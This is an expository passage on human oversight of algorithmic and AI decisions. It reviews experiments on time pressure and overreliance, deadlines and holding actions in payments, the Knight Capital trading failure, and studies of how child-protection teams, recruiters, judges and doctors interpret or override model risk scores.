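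People also differed consistently in how much they relied on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would overrely in the second half, whereas personality questionnaires predicted this only weakly. The half of the participants who overrelied less achieved synergy even under time pressure. Asking the others to give their own answer first raised their accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an organisation could check reviewers' records and slow down only those who tend to overrely on the AI.

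### When people have already given an answer

In the human-first order, a deadline can shorten the time people have to form a view or the time they have to reconsider it. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) varied the two separately in tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating counts. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of having longer to form a view depended on the task.

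These participants already had an answer of their own, and they generally stuck to it because changing it meant taking the time to work out why the AI disagreed. That is why the result seems to contradict the experiments on anchoring, in which less time led people to follow the AI more.

Haduong and Smith (2024) report a different kind of harm in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task at which people barely beat chance, and chose cases so that the AI was right only half the time. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. They earned 50 cents for each correct decision, but in the timed cases they had to finish within 30 seconds to earn it.

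In Haduong and Smith's study, participants became worse at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice when they had a time limit. The decline was clearest when the AI's answer came with a written explanation. ChatGPT had generated these explanations and could have produced one for either answer. One participant reported accepting the AI's answer whenever there was a time limit.

The countdown made participants hurry more than the deadline required. They took about 30 seconds per review on average without a time limit, but only about 20 with a 30-second limit.

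*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0% of the time.

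Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of these rounds. That figure is probably too high. For the public, it is based on 1,592 rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

Everyone in this study worked under a time limit, so it can't show how the limit affected their decisions. Cadets had also done better than the public in the untimed practice rounds, with 77% correct against 52%. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they had read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they had read that it was still in training. This information made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' results suggest that at least some people can apply what they learned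 earlier about how far to trust a system, even when they have only seconds to decide.

### Professionals under a clock

Experts rely more on AI under time pressure too, but perhaps not by much. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate. For half the images, they saw a ten-second countdown, and the software blurred the image after 7.5 seconds.

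Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as

|final estimate − own estimate| / (|final estimate − own estimate| + |final estimate − AI's estimate|).

An expert who first said 30%, saw the AI's estimate of 50% and settled on 40% would have an index of 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average index was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. If the expert's first estimate and the AI's were 20 points apart, that increase would move the final answer about one point closer to the AI's. The index is calculated the same way for good and bad advice, so it doesn't show whether the hurried estimates were worse.

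*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports almost the same rise, from 0.48 to 0.54, also with 28 participants. It is probably a second analysis of the same experiment, so it adds little independent support.

Rosbach and colleagues found that *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour advice that agrees with one's own view, weakened slightly under time pressure. They had expected it to strengthen. Experts with less time may have followed the AI with less regard for whether it agreed with them.

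In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), 36 cadets and officers in Brussels had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks. They attacked in 96% of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong, and 60% where a military gain conflicted with likely harm to civilians. Salatino and colleagues report that the time limit had no effect on these percentages, but they don't report how often participants followed wrong advice from the AI. Overreliance may therefore have risen under the shorter limit without changing the total number of attacks.

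The participants felt slightly less responsible when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 70.8 with 4 seconds and 73.3 with 15. AI advice made a larger difference, lowering the rating from 75.2 to 69.1. When an organisation keeps a person in the loop so that someone takes responsibility, short deadlines and AI advice can both make that person feel less responsible.

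Salatino and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with other kinds of automated advice. When people managing unmanned vehicles had 12 seconds instead of 25, they noticed fewer of the system's errors. In a luggage-screening task, people did worse with 4.5 seconds than with 9, whether or not they had automated advice.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict between results probably comes from which phase of the decision the deadline shortens. People who see the AI's answer from the start tend to keep it when they run out of time. People who answer first and then have little time to reconsider tend to keep their own answer. If the time to answer and the time to reconsider are both short, people have less reason to trust their own answer and less time to examine the AI's. That may be why Haduong and Smith's participants became worse at using both good and bad advice. No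 single experiment has tested this whole explanation, but it fits most of the results.

*How hard the task is* also matters, because extra time helps only if people can use it. Rastogi and colleagues' participants had practised and could find a reversed prediction if they looked at the data for long enough. Judging hotel reviews is so hard that another minute with the same text may not help. On easy cases, people may need so little time that the deadline makes no difference.

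The third factor is *how good the AI is*. In the alien puzzles, the AI scored 0.70, only slightly more than unaided people without a deadline (0.66) but far more than unaided people with one (0.51), so it was reasonable to rely on it more under a deadline. When the AI is right only half the time, as in the hotel experiment, relying on it more brings no such benefit. Greater reliance is therefore harmful only if people also get worse at noticing when the AI is wrong, or if the mistakes they miss are unusually serious.

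Following the AI can even be rational for a reviewer who is more accurate than it is. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model. A person who wants to maximise their own reward will follow the AI when

*P*(AI is right) ≥ *P*(person is right) − *e* / (*g* + *l*),

where *e* is the cost of the effort of working out the answer, *g* is what the person gains from a correct decision and *l* what they lose from a wrong one.

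For example, suppose a correct decision adds 10 points to a reviewer's performance score and a mistake takes off 10. If working through a case takes effort that the reviewer values at 2 points, the last term is 2/20, or 10 percentage points. A reviewer who would be right 85% of the time working alone then does best to follow any AI that is right at least 75% of the time. If a growing queue doubles the value the reviewer puts on that effort, this threshold drops to 65%. The employer may lose far more from a mistake than the reviewer does, and would want the reviewer to check more cases.

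Better incentives can partly close this gap. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted images within five minutes. A bonus for images they classified correctly on their own reduced overreliance and improved results when it applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low. When it applied to every image, some participants pursued the bonus even though this made them less accurate. Everyone had the same five minutes, so the experiment didn't test whether the bonus can make up for a shorter deadline. But it does suggest that paying reviewers by the number of cases they close will increase overreliance.

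### Is the deadline real?

Before an organisation decides where to place a person, it should check how much time there really is. A deadline is real if something bad happens when it passes, such as the money leaving, the patient getting worse or the bank breaking a rule on payment times. It is self-imposed if the organisation could move it without much harm. Daily quotas, targets for average handling time and countdowns on a reviewer's screen are often self-imposed.

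A manager can test a deadline by asking what would happen if the decision took effect an hour or a day later. If the decision is to refuse a loan, the applicant would usually wait a little longer, but a bank handling an instant payment in euros would miss the ten-second limit in EU law.

The time budget also differs from the time a reviewer spends on the case. Suppose a lender promises a decision within two days and each loan officer has to handle 160 applications in an eight-hour day. The time budget is two days, but the officer has only three minutes per application on average. To give reviewers more time per case, the lender has to hire more officers, send them fewer cases or let the simple ones go through automatically. Extending the deadline to four days wouldn't help, because the officers would still have the same number of applications per day.

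Countdowns are especially suspect because people in the experiments hurried more than they needed to and kept hurrying after the clock was removed. If there is no real deadline, a manager can monitor the queue length without showing each reviewer a timer.

Once the organisation knows the real time budget, it can decide what people should do:

| Time budget | What people can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
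| Milliseconds | Set limits beforehand; the system must stop itself | Share trading |
| Seconds to minutes | Veto a decision or handle the exceptions | Instant payments |
| Hours to days | Approve each decision after their own look at the case | Loans, job applications |
| Weeks | Gather facts, compare alternatives and argue about aims | Entering a new market |

These are the most human judgement that each time budget allows. A decision that can wait for weeks may still be so trivial that software should make it.

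### Milliseconds: Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its trading software ran out of control. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI, but a fast AI system could fail in the same way. According to the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, Knight had left a defective, unused function in the program that sent its orders to the market. Staff then installed new code incorrectly, which triggered the old function. The program could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

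In 45 minutes, the program turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning, according to the SEC's order.

People had some chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff automated emails about the fault (97 of them, according to Finance Magnates), but Investment Executive reports that Knight failed to act on them. Later, technology staff looked for the cause while the orders continued.

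Knight had also decided in advance how much capital it would put at risk, and had set limits. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the firm's risk monitor had no link to the program that entered the orders, so exceeding the limits did not stop the orders.

A simple estimate shows whether a person can supervise a fast system:

damage before it stops = damage per minute × minutes until somebody stops it.

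Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute during the incident. At that rate, it would have lost about $50 million if a supervisor had taken five minutes to notice the problem, understand it and switch the program off. The unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, so an automatic stop set at $50 million of such positions would have acted after about 20 seconds at that pace.

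Software has to be able to check the limit without diagnosing the fault. For a trading program, the limit could be the total value of open positions, or the number of trades for each customer order. A limit that is too low will also stop the program on a busy but normal day, so someone has to weigh the harm from needless stops against the damage the program could do. After a stop, people have time to investigate, and a person should decide when to restart the program.

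### Seconds to minutes: vetoes and exceptions

A person with only a few seconds or minutes can stop an action or handle the few cases that need special attention, but usually can't investigate every case. Sometimes they won't respond at all, so the organisation has to choose what happens if nobody acts.

That default should be whichever automatic decision has the lower expected loss. In the earlier payment example, releasing a payment with a 2% chance of fraud costs €20 on average and blocking it costs €49, so the bank should release it if the analyst doesn't respond. At 15%, releasing costs €150 and blocking €42.50, so the bank should block the payment unless the analyst approves it. A single default for all payments would be wrong at one of these two risk levels.

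The experiments also suggest how to prepare people to veto a decision quickly. People in a hurry may not read the whole case, so the screen should show the few facts most likely to change the decision, such as whether the receiving account was opened yesterday. A fluent paragraph arguing for the AI's answer may do more harm than good. Reviewers should learn beforehand where the system tends to fail, because they won't have time to work it out during a case.

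There must also be few enough alerts for the analyst to consider each one. An analyst who gets 60 alerts an hour can spend at most a minute on each, even if the bank may hold the payments for half an hour. An analyst with formal authority to veto hundreds of decisions an hour has real influence over very few of them.

### Holding actions

When a deadline is real but too short, an organisation can sometimes take a *holding action*, a temporary step that prevents the harm and leaves both final decisions open. For example, a bank can freeze a suspicious payment, which gives it minutes instead of seconds to decide whether the payment is fraudulent. If the payment turns out to be legitimate, the bank releases it, and if it is fraudulent, the money is still there.

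The payment example shows how much such a freeze is worth. The table compares a ten-minute review, which is possible only with a freeze, with the cheapest option without one:

| Fraud probability | Cheapest without a freeze | Ten-minute review | Value of the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Thirty-second review, €18.30 | €14.45 | €3.85 |
| 5% | Thirty-second review, €30.00 | €17.38 | €12.62 |
| 15% | Block, €42.50 | €27.13 | €15.37 |
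| 40% | Block, €30.00 | €51.50 | None |

The cost of the ten-minute review already includes ordinary delay. If freezing a payment also costs customers an average of €5 in annoyance or disrupted plans, the bank should freeze payments at 5% and 15%, but not at 2%, and block them outright at 40%.

A holding action must be easy to reverse, and somebody has to use the extra time. Under one rule in the Brazilian simulation, about half of the holds expired before an analyst dealt with the payment, so those customers waited without getting a review. Each hold therefore needs a person responsible for ending it and a default outcome for when it expires. The organisation should also tell the people affected about the hold, since they may have the missing information.

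Some apparent holds are final decisions in practice. If a bank freezes the deposit on a house for a day, the buyer may lose the house. If an employer puts an application on hold until the job has gone to someone else, it has rejected the applicant. A delay counts as a hold only if the person affected will be in nearly the same position when it ends.

Other fields have holding actions too. A lender can keep an existing credit line open while an officer reconsiders it, and a website can hide a post until a moderator has read it. Agency staff worried about a child might arrange for a relative to stay overnight. That intrudes on the family but is much easier to undo than taking the child away, and it gives staff time to speak to the people involved.

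### Hours, days and weeks

When a decision can take hours or days, human review can be meaningful because the reviewer has time to open the documents, call the applicant and form their own view of the case. An organisation that gives the reviewer only the model's summary and a button to approve it wastes most of that time. Keeping the reviewer independent of the AI's answer is a separate problem that extra time doesn't automatically solve.

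Most of the evidence on time pressure comes from decisions that take seconds, so a rise of a few points in reliance may not carry over to decisions that take days. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes a longer experiment, in which people built web applications with AI tools in either one hour or four. But the researchers assumed that the shorter limit would raise reliance, and they designed the experiment to check a new measure of reliance, not to test that assumption.

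With weeks to decide, people can question the aims as well as the model's answer. A company thinking of entering a new market can look for facts that the model didn't have and ask someone to argue against the plan. More time helps little if people spend it on the same information. When Haduong and Smith's participants stood to lose 80 cents for each mistake, they spent 40% longer on their first judgement, but their accuracy hardly changed. The hotel reviews they were judging gave them too little information.

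### Moving judgement earlier or later

When there is no time for a person to judge each case, people can still judge similar cases in advance and review the results afterwards.

*Moving judgement earlier* means putting it into rules, thresholds and limits. Before a bank offers instant payments, its staff can discuss how bad a missed fraud is compared with a false alarm, which payments to freeze and when software should stop all payments to an account. They can take weeks over this, consult customers and test the rules on last year's payments, none of which an analyst with thirty seconds can do.

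When staff set rules in advance, they have to decide without knowing the individual case, and any mistake in a rule affects every case it covers. A badly chosen threshold can harm thousands of customers before anyone notices, whereas an analyst who misjudges one payment harms only one. The rules therefore need an exception for cases their authors didn't foresee, and someone available to handle them.

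*Moving judgement later* means checking decisions after they have taken effect. Auditors look for patterns of error across many cases, while an appeal lets one person ask for a different result. Reviewers often know more by then, because a customer has complained or a fraud has been discovered. But an appeal can't reverse some effects of a decision, and an audit mainly helps future cases.

Bad decisions also accumulate until the audit. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions a day and a faulty rule gets 1% of them wrong. A daily audit that catches the fault would find it after about 100 mistakes, and a weekly one after about 700. If each mistake costs a few euros and the organisation can refund it, a weekly audit may be enough. If even one mistake would be a disaster, any audit would come too late, and the system needs a limit or a holding action before the decision takes effect.

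### What a strike rate does not show

The difference between an organisation's overall pace and the time available for each review is central to a dispute about the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help identify targets. US forces used the system in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. Kahn and colleagues write that it reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days.

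*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Palantir's Maven software helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

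The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in that strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer. If 50 teams had shared the work evenly, each could have spent 72 minutes on each of its targets. Staff could also have examined some targets before the war began. But the time could also have been divided unevenly, with a few careful reviews and many that took seconds.

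Even with plenty of time, a reviewer who sees only the old record can fail to notice that the intelligence is outdated. To find out how much human judgement went into the decisions, an investigator would need to know when reviewers opened each file, what information it contained, how long they spent on it and how often they rejected a proposed target.

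## How people interpret model outputs and put them in context

Even with enough time and an up-to-date file, a reviewer must work out what a model output means for the case. An accurate score can still lead to a bad decision if the reviewer misunderstands what it predicts or counts the same fact twice.

### One referral in six steps

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a tool that a large county in Colorado used to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers went through the new reports and could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 for each child. In an invented example, a school nurse calls about an eight-year-old boy who has fallen asleep in class all week and says he looks after his baby sister at night. His risk score is 15.

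The team first has to *establish what the score predicts and over what period*. A score of 15 puts the boy in the fifteenth of twenty risk groups. The model predicts a 14% chance that the agency will remove a child in that group from home within two years. For a score of 20 the chance is 48%, more than three times as high. The screen showed these percentages in a corner, but teams seem to have discussed only the score. A similar score from another tool can mean something else. A related tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicted both removal and another call to the hotline for every child in the report, but showed only the highest result (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). A high score there might concern a sibling, or mean only that another call was likely.

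Next, the team *compares that target with what the agency wants*. The developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's records, but removal depends on what the agency notices and decides, and the agency can miss harm. A high risk also doesn't mean a visit would do much good. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the year before the new report. The team wants to know whether the boy and the baby are safe tonight and whether a visit would help, but the 14% is the chance of removal over two years, which doesn't directly measure either.

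The team then *asks whether the case resembles the training data*. The model was trained on about 500,000 records of children reported in Colorado between 2010 and 2014, and most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection. If the boy's family moved from Nevada last year, most of the family's earlier history may be missing. The model treats missing history as no history of trouble, so the score of 15 may be too low.

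After that, the team *adds facts the model lacked*. The tool did not use the current allegation, because the text of new reports never reached the state's servers. The boy's nights with the baby are therefore new information. The score already reflects an earlier report about the family in Colorado, so a worker who becomes more worried because "this family has come up before" is counting that report twice.

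A rough calculation can help people judge how much a new fact should change a risk estimate. A 14% risk means odds of 14 to 86. If calls like the nurse's are four times as common for children whom the agency later removes as for other children, the odds become 56 to 86, which is a risk of 39%. The multiplier of four is a guess, but putting a number on the judgement makes it easier for colleagues to debate.

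The team also has to *weigh aims that conflict*. A visit might protect two children, but it is intrusive and can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong. The county investigates about 30% of reports, so visiting this family may mean not visiting another. The law settles some cases. A team must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and should not investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect.

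Finally, the team *turns the result into an action and records the reason*. It sends an investigator the same day and writes: "Score 15, history from Nevada missing. New: boy cares for baby overnight. Find out who is at home at night." Someone can later check whether the missing history mattered and whether the baby was alone with the boy, which a note saying only "professional judgement" would not allow.

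The same steps apply to other decisions, such as lending. A model may predict default within a year when the loan runs for ten, so its score covers only part of the bank's interest. HIIG's *AI under supervision* (2024), which outlines a research project on human oversight, points out that a credit decision may be good for the bank but not for the applicant or society.

### The broken leg

People most often go too far when adding facts to a model's output. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who compared clinicians with formulas in 1954, used an example that became known as the *broken-leg case*. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then somebody learns that the professor has just broken a leg. That person should overrule the formula, which has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to improve its predictions much.

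A professor's broken leg justifies overriding a formula that predicts a cinema visit, because it is decisive by itself, easy to verify and absent from the formula. Few of the facts that make people want to override a model have all three features. If the professor sounded tired on the phone, for example, the chance of a visit might be a little lower, but not below 50%.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. Suppose a formula gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right, and 20 of its 100 errors occur because it leaves out a rare but decisive fact, such as a broken leg. A person who overrides only those 20 predictions raises the total to 920. If the same person also overrides 100 ordinary cases, about 92 of those changes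 turn a right prediction into a wrong one and about 8 do the reverse. The total then falls to about 836, well below the formula's 900, even though the person caught every real exception.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

De-Arteaga and colleagues used a software fault to study whether people notice when a score is wrong. Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016 and later discovered that the software had been feeding the model some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of past events. The researchers compared the scores that hotline workers had seen with the scores they should have seen, using 11,802 reports in which the workers had a real choice.

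If the predicted risk of removal was in the top range, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Workers still sent only 66% of these reports for investigation, and 57% of those labelled mandatory because of the fault alone.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, which they mostly missed except at the very top of the scale. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The investigators who then visited the families also considered the underestimated reports more serious, opening a case for more than half of them and for 15% of the others.

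This is good evidence that people can protect an organisation against faulty data, but weaker evidence that they would improve on a model that works, because the workers could look up the data the model should have received in the county's records. Most of the errors in the scores were also small. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that these workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and they doubt whether newcomers would do as well.

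Grimon and Mills cite two other before-and-after studies of risk scores in child protection. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) and Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024) found smaller racial disparities in interventions when workers had the scores, but the effects on children's welfare were less clear.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested a working model in a trial that followed 4,681 children. For 17 months from November 2020, a random draw determined whether a team could see a household's scores. Teams with access wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases.

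Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions with injuries, although a difference of that size could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Teams that could see the score chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. Among investigated children, for example, the share with an injury that the agency discovered rose from 6% to about 11%.

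The teams' notes may show how a score could help people who didn't simply follow it. With the score available, teams mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 percentage points more often and used words such as "new" and "prior" 4.3 points more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left the team more time to discuss what had changed. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear". However, the notes varied in quality and the shifts in wording were small, so this explanation is less certain than the improvement.

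It is also uncertain whether the teams did better than the model would have alone. The law ruled out testing that directly, so Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favoured the rule, the teams did about as well or slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Another comparison supports the teams' discretion more clearly. Without the tool, children who scored 20 and whom the teams did not investigate later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm-related hospital visits than average. With the tool, the gap was only 0.1. Requiring the teams to investigate every child who scored 20 would therefore have achieved little.

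### Recruiters who overrule a test

In hiring, overrides had the opposite effect. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but recruiters could still hire whomever they preferred. The data from after the test was introduced cover 445 recruiters, about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires.

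The researchers counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired someone with a worse colour while an applicant with a better one was not hired. On average, recruiters made 22% of the exceptions their applicant pool allowed. At the same location and with similar applicants, a recruiter whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time. Retention mattered to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first weeks in paid training.

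In data on output per hour from six of the firms, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that recruiters were choosing people who would work harder while they stayed. They also looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over for a red one but hired in a later month. The green applicants in this group stayed 14% longer than the red applicants hired before them, and the yellow applicants stayed 12% longer.

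The main weakness is that the data don't include job offers. Hiring a yellow applicant after every green one turned down the job was no mistake, but it counts as an exception. The results held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such hires are less likely.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large US city. When deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, the judges could legally consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a hearing or commit another crime. The case is unusually clear because the judges and the algorithm officially had the same aim. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

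These overrides are hard to check because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on court shifts that assigned judges to defendants almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. They measured how misconduct changed from the stricter judges to those who released nearly everyone. From this they estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would offend or miss a hearing if the court released everybody. They repeated the estimate for defendants below each risk score, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at different release rates. They could then compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that lenient judges did not look worse merely for being lenient.

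About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, and nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm.

The more and less accurate judges used the recorded risk factors in much the same way, but differed in what else they considered. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address and too little to the report's warnings about serious risk. They also detained more low-risk people after another defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

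Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to identify reliably which judges were good. An employer with a few dozen overrides per reviewer therefore can't rank its reviewers this way. It could learn more by pooling overrides across reviewers and comparing them by reason, for example those that cite a verified new fact with those that cite a general impression.

Whether people override a model also depends on more than their beliefs about the risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail cases in which judges only sometimes received an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases, separately from the effect of the prediction. One explanation is that judges risk less blame if a defendant reoffends after they followed a recommendation.

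### What the useful facts had in common

The child-protection teams had a fresh account of the case, which the judges mostly lacked. The judges usually decided from a short report before the hearing, and hearings lasted less than five minutes, typically without questions to the defendant. Much of what the judges could add was therefore information in that report that the algorithm didn't use. Recruiters interviewed candidates but probably didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their impressions were wrong.

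These studies differ in too many ways to prove that the source of the information explains their different results. Colorado, for example, also used teams and measured hospital visits rather than arrests or resignations. But the pattern fits Meehl's argument that a person should override a formula because of a strong fact it leaves out, not because of a different feeling about the facts it already uses.

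### How professionals work with outputs

Fieldwork shows what people do between seeing an output and making a decision. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of a child-welfare agency, argues that researchers need fieldwork because most experiments leave out the organisational pressure, deadlines and scarce resources that shape such decisions. In medicine too, comparatively few studies of clinical AI follow clinicians as they use it in practice, according to Wilson, Natali and colleagues in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*.

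*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports observations of radiologists in three departments of a US hospital. The AI tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first impressions and gave no reasons, which made the radiologists less certain. All three departments could have claimed to have a human in the loop, but only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the AI results in their final judgements. They examined each disagreement until they could relate the AI's finding to something they knew or could see on the scan. Radiologists in the other two departments, which dealt with breast cancer and bone age, didn't do this, and the tools contributed little.

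Some organisations give the job of interpreting model outputs to a *knowledge broker*, someone who explains one group's work to another. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes a 31-month study of the Dutch police as they introduced an algorithm that predicted where and when crimes would happen. Intelligence officers had to explain its predictions to police managers. At first they passed the predictions on, then they began to interpret them, and eventually they chose which ones the managers saw. Like the managers, the officers couldn't find out why the algorithm made a prediction, so they ended up replacing its predictions with their own judgement.

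The officers' judgement may have been better than the algorithm's, but the managers could no longer tell which they were following. A broker should therefore pass on the model's original output along with any change and the reason for it. Otherwise the organisation can't find out whether the model or the broker is right more often.

Language models change what people need to interpret. They can process the notes of a call or a doctor's visit, so they miss fewer facts. In Colorado, the model lacked the current allegation because of where the text was stored. A language model with access to that text could have used it, but still couldn't have used facts that nobody had written down. Language model outputs also often lack a fixed target, such as removal within two years, so the reader has to work out what question they answer.

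Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a decision-support system over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. A language model read clinicians' notes during the visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with comments on possible mistakes. Clinicians kept control of the decision. Independent doctors found that clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinics had also coached staff in how to use the alerts, so the result reflects the combined effect of the model and the coaching.

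### What explanations and confidence scores contribute

An explanation is most useful when it shows which inputs the model used and their values. A worker who sees "previous reports: 0" when the file contains four will know that something is wrong. Workers are also less likely to count the family's history twice if they can see that the score already includes it.

The Allegheny tool showed workers only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have made workers trust the summary and stop opening the records. They also cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined, explanations were associated with better results only when participants also got feedback.

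If a model is well calibrated, its confidence score shows how often it is right about cases with similar inputs. The score helps people judge whether a new fact is strong enough to overturn a prediction, since this takes much stronger evidence at 99% than at 60%. But the score can't reflect a fact that the model never received. For example, a formula that gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema will still give 90% after he breaks his leg if the injury isn't among its inputs.

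### Testing whether people add information

An organisation can test whether its experts know something that the model's inputs don't contain. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) look for pairs of cases with the same inputs but different expert decisions. If the expert has no further information, chance determines which case got which decision, so swapping the decisions should improve the results about as often as it worsens them.

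They applied this to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often use a score based on nine measurements, such as blood pressure and pulse, to decide whether such patients need to stay in hospital. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on all nine. A pair was informative if the doctors had admitted only one of the two, and only one later needed urgent treatment, died or came back to hospital after going home. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44 informative pairs. They would have got about 22 right by chance.

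So the doctors knew something useful, possibly whether the patient took blood thinners, which increase the risk of severe bleeding and are not part of the score. Yet only 55% of their decisions were correct, while a simple cut-off on the score could reach 79%. The doctors admitted 86% of patients to avoid missing almost anyone in danger, whereas that cut-off would have missed about a quarter of the patients in danger. Someone can have valuable information and still make less accurate decisions overall, so comparing accuracy alone would have hidden what the doctors could contribute.

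The test needs many cases. Only six of the 100 pairs were informative, so the doctors' five correct choices could have been luck. The test is also difficult when a model has hundreds of inputs, because exact matches are rare. The organisation can then match cases on the model's score instead, which shows whether the experts add anything to that particular model. A positive result doesn't mean that people should make the decision, because the hospital could also record the missing fact, such as the use of blood thinners, and give it to the model.

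In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) group cases that a model cannot distinguish and use human judgement only in the groups where it has improved predictions. They found that such groups exist even when the algorithm is better than people on average, and that an organisation can identify them in advance.

### When new information changes the decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that tests of added information can make human review look too valuable, because better information has no value unless it changes the decision. They measure the value of review by what the organisation would lose if it learned the new information but still took the action that was best without it.

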